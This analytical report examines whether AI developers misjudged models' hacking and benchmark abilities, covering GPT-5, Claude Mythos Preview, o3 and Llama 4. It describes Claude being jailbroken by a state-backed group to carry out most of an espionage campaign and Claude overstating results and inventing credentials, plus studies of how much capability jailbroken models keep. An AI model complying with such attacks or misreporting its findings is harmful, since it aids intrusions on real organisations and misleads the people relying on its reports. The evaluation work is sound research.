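The ranking holds up less well. OpenAI's main finding was that GPT-5 was no better than o3, though a few paragraphs later it published evidence for a different conclusion. Two outside testers, using different tasks and scaffolds, also disagreed with the finding. Pattern Labs saw a clear improvement. XBOW published no score for o3, but de Moor and Ziegler write that they had got little out of it, while GPT-5 gave the largest gain of any model they had integrated. They think the difference may come from GPT-5's ability to write long, correct sequences of commands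 that explore a system and act on the result in one go. A buyer or government relying on OpenAI's comparison would have expected no change in hacking ability from o3 to GPT-5, which was wrong for at least some well-designed scaffolds.

XBOW's results don't show that GPT-5 should have been rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. XBOW's examples were flaws in websites, which OpenAI considers less important for this purpose than flaws in operating systems. XBOW's agent had also been breaking into live targets with the older models, Sonnet and Gemini, so if that were enough for a High rating, they would have deserved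 one too.

These findings weaken OpenAI's argument that GPT-5 fell short of the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had inferred this from low test scores, but a score that is only a lower bound on a model's ability can't show that the model is below a threshold. In the same August system card, OpenAI was more cautious about biology and chemistry, treating GPT-5 as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

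OpenAI first took that approach to hacking on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main tests, including 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that the model was High. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. The evidence for a High rating was still mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a harder set of multi-stage scenarios from Irregular. It also owed one of its early successes on OpenAI's simulated networks to a mistake in the test's set-up, and it failed that scenario after OpenAI fixed the mistake.

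The models also changed in the six months between the two decisions, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI was slow to recognise what GPT-5 could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's own capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI responded by changing its procedure, and TechInformed reported that it had begun planning and testing as if each new model could reach High. In March 2026, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

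### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run software. After a ten-day investigation, it concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

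People did unusually little of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from surveying the targets to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In its shorter account, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

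Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80% to 90% figure is a share of effort, not a success rate, and Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. If "a handful" means four or five, the campaign succeeded against about one target in six or seven, and nobody knows how the same group would have done without Claude. The remaining 10% to 20% of the effort included some of the most important work, such as choosing whom to attack. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which does not name the victims or the version of Claude involved. In its first summary, Anthropic wrote that Claude made thousands of requests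 per second at the peak, but it corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

### What Anthropic had said about its models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that expert testers found the model "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Weeks later, Anthropic announced that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work in a real espionage campaign, and many readers compared the two statements. Anthropic had detected the campaign before it released Sonnet 4.5, so the attackers were presumably using an older model. That would make the contrast greater, because Sonnet 4.5 scored better on hacking tests than any earlier Claude.

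The relevant pre-release estimates are from May 2025, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and from August, for Opus 4.1. The Claude 4 system card concluded that the models did not show "catastrophically risky" hacking ability. With 30 attempts per task, Opus 4 solved two of four tasks that involved attacks across several machines, and Sonnet 4 solved one. Anthropic considered such attacks the closest to real operations. In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) added that Opus 4 had become much better at multi-step attacks but still struggled to stick to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles.

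Anthropic treated Opus 4.1 as a small update and tested it less thoroughly. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports only some of the usual hacking tests, with no new assessment by government partners and no sessions with expert testers. The model solved 18 of 35 public capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 16 for Opus 4. If the attackers used Opus 4.1, these results were the latest published estimate of its abilities.

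The campaign did not plainly refute any of this. A few successful intrusions are serious, but they are not the kind of catastrophe Anthropic had in mind. The company also had no formal threshold for hacking ability, so it made no threshold decision that could turn out to be wrong. The Claude 4 card even listed a danger close to what happened, in which a model lets an elite group run many operations in parallel, perhaps with a scaffold built by experts.

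The sentence about Sonnet 4.5 is harder to defend. It can be true if "mostly autonomous" means that the model runs an entire operation without help. In the campaign, the attackers' software helped Claude by keeping track of each operation and passing it one task at a time, which made up for the weakness with long plans that Anthropic had described in July. But a state-backed group can build such software, and Anthropic acknowledged in the Sonnet 4.5 card that a model may strengthen a sophisticated group while doing only a small part of an attack. The model's performance on its own is therefore a poor measure of the danger from such groups.

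Anthropic's tests had also moved further from the attackers' set-up. For Opus 4, the company used simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines and gave the model a specialised hacking scaffold. It gave Sonnet 4.5 only a command line, reasoning that better models needed the scaffold less. Sonnet 4.5 obtained no critical data on five of the networks, which Anthropic took as evidence of a critical gap in the model's ability to run an operation on its own. The command-line test was a reasonable way to measure what the model could do alone, but it probably understated what a well-equipped group could do with it.

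Anthropic's public tone soon changed. On 3 October, days after the Sonnet 4.5 card and six weeks before the company disclosed the campaign, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) said that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity and that models were now useful in practice. The espionage case therefore suggests that Anthropic probably underestimated how much Claude could help a skilled, well-funded attacker. The size and direction of any error cannot be calculated, because the model used in the campaign is unknown and no earlier test measured the same thing.

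### What a jailbreak can prove

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the group had to get round its safeguards first. A jailbreak like this usually shows that the developer overestimated its safeguards, although people often cite it as proof that the developer underestimated its model.

Developers try to measure ability without letting refusals get in the way. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5 that lacked the usual refusals, much as it later did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused 30% of the questions or deliberately limited its answers to them, which made it look weaker than it was. Anthropic checked for refusals in Claude 4's hacking tests and found that they had not lowered the scores. If a jailbreak later gets the public version to do something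 the developer had already seen in testing, the estimate of its ability was still right. It was too low only if the jailbroken model does something it couldn't do in testing even without refusals. In the espionage campaign, Claude's compliance was a failure of safeguards, and the amount of work it then did is the evidence about its ability.

Counting successful jailbreaks can also exaggerate what attackers gain, because a model that agrees to answer may answer badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the effect by making models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, to which the right answers are known. They then applied eight known jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the model's normal accuracy:

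jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 92%. In one test, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that normally got 94% of school-level maths problems right lost 91% of its accuracy, leaving it at about 8% on the questions it didn't refuse. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer would be. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%, so counting only refusals would have made the attacks look almost completely successful.

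Newer models lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice biology questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting. Nikolić and colleagues had compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger ones did not lose less, so the trend may depend on the type of model or on the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also asked each question in ten different ways and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

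Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so the averages partly reflect attacks that would fail in practice. But the strongest one got past them on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. A skilled attacker who jailbreaks a new model may now be able to use nearly all of its capabilities.

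Jailbreaks may weaken a model more on long tasks. They lowered performance more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions that only tested knowledge. In a preliminary experiment in which Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Hacking is also agentic work, so the attackers in 2025 may have been using a weakened Claude, and the jailbreak may have contributed to the results Claude invented. Anthropic attributes these to hallucination, the general tendency of language models to make things up. It doesn't give an error rate for the same work without a jailbreak, so the two causes can't be separated.

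## Claude Mythos Preview: a high estimate disputed after the announcement

Anthropic's 2025 estimates of Claude's hacking ability looked too low after attackers used the model, but critics said its next major estimate was too high. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and withheld it from general release largely because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said that in a few weeks of testing, Mythos had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found nearly all of them without human steering.

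Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* that around 40 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve of them belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before other companies' models caught up. Anthropic expected them to catch up in six to 18 months. Sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating and that cheaper models could already do much the same.

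### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic claimed a large improvement in two separate abilities, finding flaws and exploiting them. A flaw is a mistake in the code, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the mistake, for instance to run the attacker's own program on someone else's computer.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In another test, each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and an automatic grader rated the worst crash the model could cause from 1 to 5. Mythos reached level 5, full control of the program's behaviour, on ten targets. Opus 4.6's best result was a single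 crash at level 3.

Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws by running Claude Code in an isolated container with a program and its source code, and giving it a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. They started each copy of the model on a different file, taking the most promising files first. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine.

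Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports so that it could later prove the reports existed in April. The claim that thousands of the flaws were serious was partly a projection. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, but Anthropic was paying the contractors. Anthropic also sells access to its models, and calling one too dangerous to release is good advertising. But Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. Mythos found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely.

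Anthropic could have overstated the leap from older models to Mythos by rating Mythos too high or by rating the older models too low. People often treated these as one criticism. But if a cheap public model could already find the same flaws, Mythos might still be as good as Anthropic said, and restricting it would achieve little.

### What small models saw when AISLE showed them the code

The best-known test of older models came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. The system works with any developer's model, so AISLE benefits if customers believe that the model matters less than the system around it. Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, makes that argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

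AISLE took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the function containing each one, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. Each model got a single question and some context about the code, but no tools.

The flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is a classic buffer overflow. A function copies data from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, but the only length check allows 400 bytes, so an attacker can overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory. All eight models found the flaw, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

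AISLE then told the models which of FreeBSD's defences didn't apply and asked how an attacker might proceed. The models outlined sensible attacks. When AISLE added that the full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes and the overflow had room for only 304, none of them thought of splitting the attack across several network requests, as Mythos had. Some proposed other ways round the problem, but nobody ran them.

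The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because three things have to go wrong. The code doesn't check the lower end of a range of numbers sent by the other computer. If an attacker picks a number about two billion away from the expected one, the subtraction that compares them overflows, and the code treats the attacker's number as both too low and too high. The program then deletes the last entry in a list, tries to attach something to it, and crashes. One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, identified all of these steps, and another, Kimi K2, identified some of them. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, assessed the OpenBSD code as robust.

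After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the models, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the test with seven models and published the results. In 19 runs on the repaired code, the models raised 13 false alarms. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time about both the flawed and the repaired code.

This makes "eight out of eight" much weaker evidence, because a model that calls both the broken and the repaired code vulnerable has not shown that it can tell them apart. On a large program, false alarms would also far outnumber real finds. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, and a model flags all ten. If it also flags 68% of the sound ones, the rate in AISLE's runs, someone has to sort through about 6,800 false alarms. Freshly repaired code probably looks more suspicious than most sound code, but even a tenth of that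 rate would mean about 680 false alarms.

AISLE's test can therefore show that small models understand a flaw when someone points them to it, but not that they would have found it. Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan, although he adds that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search in a similar way. AISLE's own record is better evidence of what older models could do. Between mid-2025 and the Mythos announcement, its system found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Earlier models could therefore find serious flaws in well-tested code, at least in a system built by specialists.

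### What larger models missed when Semgrep gave them the whole file

Ten days after the announcement, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a harder version of the test. Five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) were given the entire file containing each flaw and asked to find it. Each model had eight tries at each flaw, and none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer.

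Several runs came close on FreeBSD. GPT-5.4 twice named the right function as its main finding and described a way past the length check. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after starting with a wrong answer. Semgrep's top grade also required the exact size of the overflow or the limit that allowed it, and no run earned that grade, even when Semgrep showed the models only that function. A maintainer might well have found the flaw from GPT-5.4's two better reports, so "no correct detections" is partly a result of strict grading.

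The failure was clearer on OpenBSD, where only one run in 40 made the right function its main finding, and that run missed part of the explanation. When shown only that function, most runs identified two of the three parts of the flaw. The part they missed appears to be the wraparound, which AISLE had hinted at by telling its models to consider "wraparound behavior".

Semgrep's design shows that finding the right place is a large part of the work, but eight tries are too few to show that older models can't do it. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, though these were spread over many files. Neither AISLE nor Semgrep tested Mythos, so there is no direct comparison on the same files with the same number of runs. Semgrep also makes code-scanning software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that models work better when conventional software first picks out the suspicious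 code.

### One flaw in cURL and 271 in Firefox

Results from software projects are more direct evidence of whether Anthropic rated Mythos too high. The most quoted disappointing result comes from cURL, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg, cURL's founder and lead developer, recalls that the first Mythos scan found one low-severity problem.

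Stenberg never used the model himself. Someone else with access ran the scan and sent a report, which arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The cURL security team agreed that one was a security flaw. Of the other four, three were behaviour that cURL's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms. Earlier AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in cURL and to the publication of probably a dozen or more security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He has no product competing with Anthropic's, though he sells support for cURL.

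Mythos probably missed a good many flaws when it scanned cURL. By late May the project had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for publication, a record for cURL. By November it had confirmed 81 in 2026, around 50 of them since the May count. It is very unlikely that all of these were in code written after the scan. This weakens a common defence of Mythos, that there was little left to find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly suggested that earlier tools had already found what Mythos could have. One scan by one unnamed person is weak evidence of the most the model can do, but it found much less than readers of the announcement would have expected.

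By contrast, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported another 41 bugs. The remaining 111 came from internal work. Mythos also found about a third of those, which were fixed in other releases.

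Mozilla had early access to the model and an interest in presenting Firefox as secure, but its engineers had to accept and repair each bug, so the 271 bugs are much stronger evidence than a model's unchecked claims. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits. It rates a bug as high severity if the crash shows certain kinds of memory error, assuming that someone could exploit it with enough effort. An attacker would generally need to combine several such bugs to break into a browser, so the total doesn't represent 271 separate ways to break in. The cURL team applies its own standard, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

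Mozilla attributes the surge to both better models and much better methods for directing them, so the 271 bugs don't measure Mythos's advantage over older models. Mozilla had built its system around Opus 4.6, which had already found an impressive number of unknown flaws, and monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. Mozilla doesn't say how many of the 271 bugs Opus 4.6 would have found with the same system and spending.

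The two projects also used Mythos differently. cURL got one report. Mozilla ran many copies of the model in parallel on chosen files, required a repeatable test for each bug, and adjusted the system as engineers responded. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Its result is closer to the most Mythos can find, while cURL's is closer to what a busy project gets from a single scan.

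### GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos

Within weeks, tests of a competing model cast doubt on Anthropic's forecast of a six-month lead. AISI had tested Mythos on its simulated networks in April, and it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step company network. Mythos averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6, and solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 completed the network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos, and beat Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

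AISI later put GPT-5.5's count at 3 of 10 and published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table gives the number of attempts in which each model completed the whole attack. Cooling Tower is the simulated industrial network.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
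| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

Much of the argument about whether GPT-5.5 had caught up came from this change of version. According to Epoch AI, the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was the stronger one, while some early comparisons used an internal checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5. So AISI's first result was correct for the version it tested but too low for the one partners were using.

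Ten attempts are also very few. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, as the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 did on The Last Ones, they would differ by three or more successes over a third of the time. The newer Mythos's results on Cooling Tower make a real advantage more likely. AISI doesn't sell models, but its networks are undefended, so it cannot tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

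XBOW, the penetration-testing company that had found GPT-5 better than OpenAI's tests suggested, tried Mythos at Anthropic's invitation. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) calls the model a major advance, substantially better than its predecessors at spotting possible flaws, especially when it can read the source code. But SecurityWeek reported that Mythos was weaker at confirming that an exploit worked and tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. On website flaws with a fixed token budget, it did better than Opus 4.6 but worse than GPT-5.5.

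XBOW (2026) also argues that companies need much more than a model that finds bugs. That claim suits its business, but other firms had a similar experience. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that firms that tried Mythos and its rivals consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and separated real flaws from noise. Anthropic, by contrast, had reported that its engineers with no security training could ask Mythos for an exploit in the evening and have one by morning.

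### Tests of exploit-building

In April, no public test was hard enough to measure how well Mythos could build exploits. Two new tests had appeared by late May, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic.

ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns to build an exploit, and a program checks how far it gets through 16 ranked capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos reached that level on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to reach it did so on two, using a proprietary scaffold that Mythos didn't have.

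ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, with a two-hour limit for each and some standard defences switched off. Mythos succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws can be exploited in this way, which would put Mythos's success rate on those at about 27%.

Anthropic had a stake in these results and ran the Claude models itself on both tests, but it gave its ExploitBench transcripts to the test's developers, who verified the results. The gaps are far too large to come from a few misjudged successes. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of them measuring exploitation. It placed Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months), so the ranges overlap.

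### Which way the errors went

The evidence shows no clear overestimate or underestimate of the models' ability to build exploits. Anthropic said that Mythos could often do what Opus 4.6 almost never could, and the new tests found the same. Anthropic's low rating of Opus 4.6 also held up for building exploits autonomously. An outside company did get Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

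Evidence from Firefox supports Anthropic's high estimate of how well Mythos can find flaws with a strong system around it. The size of the leap was probably overstated, because older models were already finding many serious flaws. Anthropic had written in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so it was mostly the public that underestimated older models. Wider use hasn't settled how much better Mythos is. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for running the model, which may explain part of the rise.

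Anthropic's tools tend to overestimate, most clearly in the number of findings that matter. In autumn 2026 the company began scanning open-source projects with a service called OSS Scanner, without officially saying which model it uses. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers the results for cURL. In September Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in cURL for a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. In November it sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. The cURL team, which had by then raised its bar for low-severity flaws, confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four. The reports were mostly right about the code but wrong about the danger in eight or nine cases out of ten. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Mythos's assessments far more often, but they were mainly reviewing memory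 errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically.

For general hacking, Anthropic overestimated its lead, and AISI's first test result was too low for the model that partners received. GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version of Mythos on The Last Ones within about a month, although Anthropic had expected rivals to need at least six months. The newer version of Mythos then did better on both networks, and the earlier version had still been improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

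## o3 and Llama 4: announced scores that the released models did not reach

AISI's first result for Mythos Preview came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners received. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI and Meta each announced scores from a version that did better than the one the public later got, so those scores were too high as forecasts of how the released models would perform.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

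OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The announcement featured two tests. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. ARC-AGI-1, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of puzzles that most people find easy. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that links them.

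Both organisations tested the released model within a week. The December figures in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The April figures come from Dataconomy, a technology news site that reported Epoch AI's result, and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

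| Test | Announced, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, smaller budget | 75.7% | 41% (low effort), 53% (medium effort) |
| ARC-AGI-1, larger budget | 87.5% | no reliable score (high effort) |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how long the released model reasons. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be the easier ones. Depending on the 63 missing answers, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, so the April test did not establish the highest score the released model could reach.

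Later figures show a smaller gap. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* page lists 61% on ARC-AGI-1 for the released o3 and 59% for o3-pro, a more expensive version from June 2025. Both are about 15 points below the December version's score on its smaller budget.

### Why o3's scores fell

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. The preview handled only text, while the released model also accepts images and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. This training exposed the preview to the puzzle format but not to the test answers, because the 100 test puzzles are separate from the training ones. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so nobody outside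 OpenAI knows how many points it added.

The preview also used a lot of computation. It produced six answers per puzzle on the smaller budget and 1,024 on the larger one. Answers averaged about 56,000 tokens on both budgets, so the extra computation went into more tries, not longer reasoning. The preview had no price, which made its cost hard to state. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper introducing ARC Prize's next test, estimated $200 per puzzle for the smaller budget and $20,000 for the larger. ARC Prize's current figures, based on what OpenAI charges for o3-pro, are $26 and $4,560. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released product offers less computation than the preview had.

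Using 172 times as much computation raised the preview's score by 12 points. But even with the smaller amount of computation, the preview scored 23 points higher than the released model at medium effort. Some of that gap may come from computation, since six answers per puzzle is still a lot, but the change of model and the practice puzzles probably account for much of it.

On FrontierMath, the gap between the announced and released scores seems to be mainly due to differences in computation. Dataconomy reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The results OpenAI published then also included a lower figure that matches Epoch AI's 10%. If that figure came from ordinary settings, the released model did about as well as the preview did with those settings.

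Epoch AI's test may also have understated the released model's ability. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold, to 1 million, in November 2025 because models were increasingly running over the limit. So o3 had about 100,000 tokens per problem in April. Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold.

The set of problems had changed too. Epoch AI tested the released model on 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. On that earlier set, a score of a quarter would mean the preview solved 45 problems. If all 45 were in the larger set and the preview failed everything else, it would have scored 15.5%. Even if Epoch AI had removed ten of the 45 to publish as examples, the preview would still have scored 12%. It would surely have solved some of the added problems, so the change of problems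 probably explains only part of the drop in score.

Both FrontierMath scores are imprecise measures of mathematical ability. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *o3* page now lists the released model at 33% on what appears to be the corrected test, above the 25% announced in 2024. But o1, the model before o3, scores 15% on the same test. The corrected problems and larger token budget have evidently raised scores in general, so the 33% can't be compared with the old 25%.

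### Correct for the preview, too high for the product

The April results come from a different model, so they don't prove that the December ones were wrong. ARC Prize ran the December test on puzzles it had kept private, and has not withdrawn either score. The scores of 75.7% and 87.5% remain valid estimates of the best the preview could score at high cost.

The 25.2% on FrontierMath has weaker support. OpenAI ran that test without Epoch AI's involvement. It had also paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch AI didn't explain this access when it announced the partnership. These are reasons to check the score independently, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

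For people who planned to use o3, the December scores were about 15 points too high on FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-1, they were about 15 points too high for the smaller budget and 26 for the larger, measured against the later score of 61%. OpenAI had used one name for both models, so customers had good reason to think that the December scores described the product they would be able to buy. Dataconomy reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI described the released o3 as more optimised for real-world use and speed. That explains the lower scores, but OpenAI could have said in December that the product would be a different model.

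The December scores were more useful as a warning of what later models would be able to do. ARC Prize wrote at the time that people could solve the puzzles for about $5 each, far less than o3 cost, but advised readers to expect AI's cost to fall quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 is now 99%. A government that took the 87.5% score seriously would have been better prepared than one that dismissed it because nobody could buy the preview.

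### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta's case involves a leaderboard with no right answers. On LMArena, previously called Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, a user types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

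Models with equal scores each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for public download on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put Maverick second, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The score came from what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version". LMArena then added the downloadable version, which The Decoder (2025) found in 32nd place on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that the differences between scores are often marginal, so the 30-place drop may overstate the difference in quality.

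Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but not how it differed. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the developer and blogger Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so people could judge the replies for themselves. Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel, quoted in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena, and that Meta had now released its open version.

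### How choosing among private versions raises a score

Meta had been testing many versions on the leaderboard before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions in March 2025, and another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private versions between January and March. LMArena let companies test private versions without publishing every score, so a company could choose among them after seeing the results. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard.

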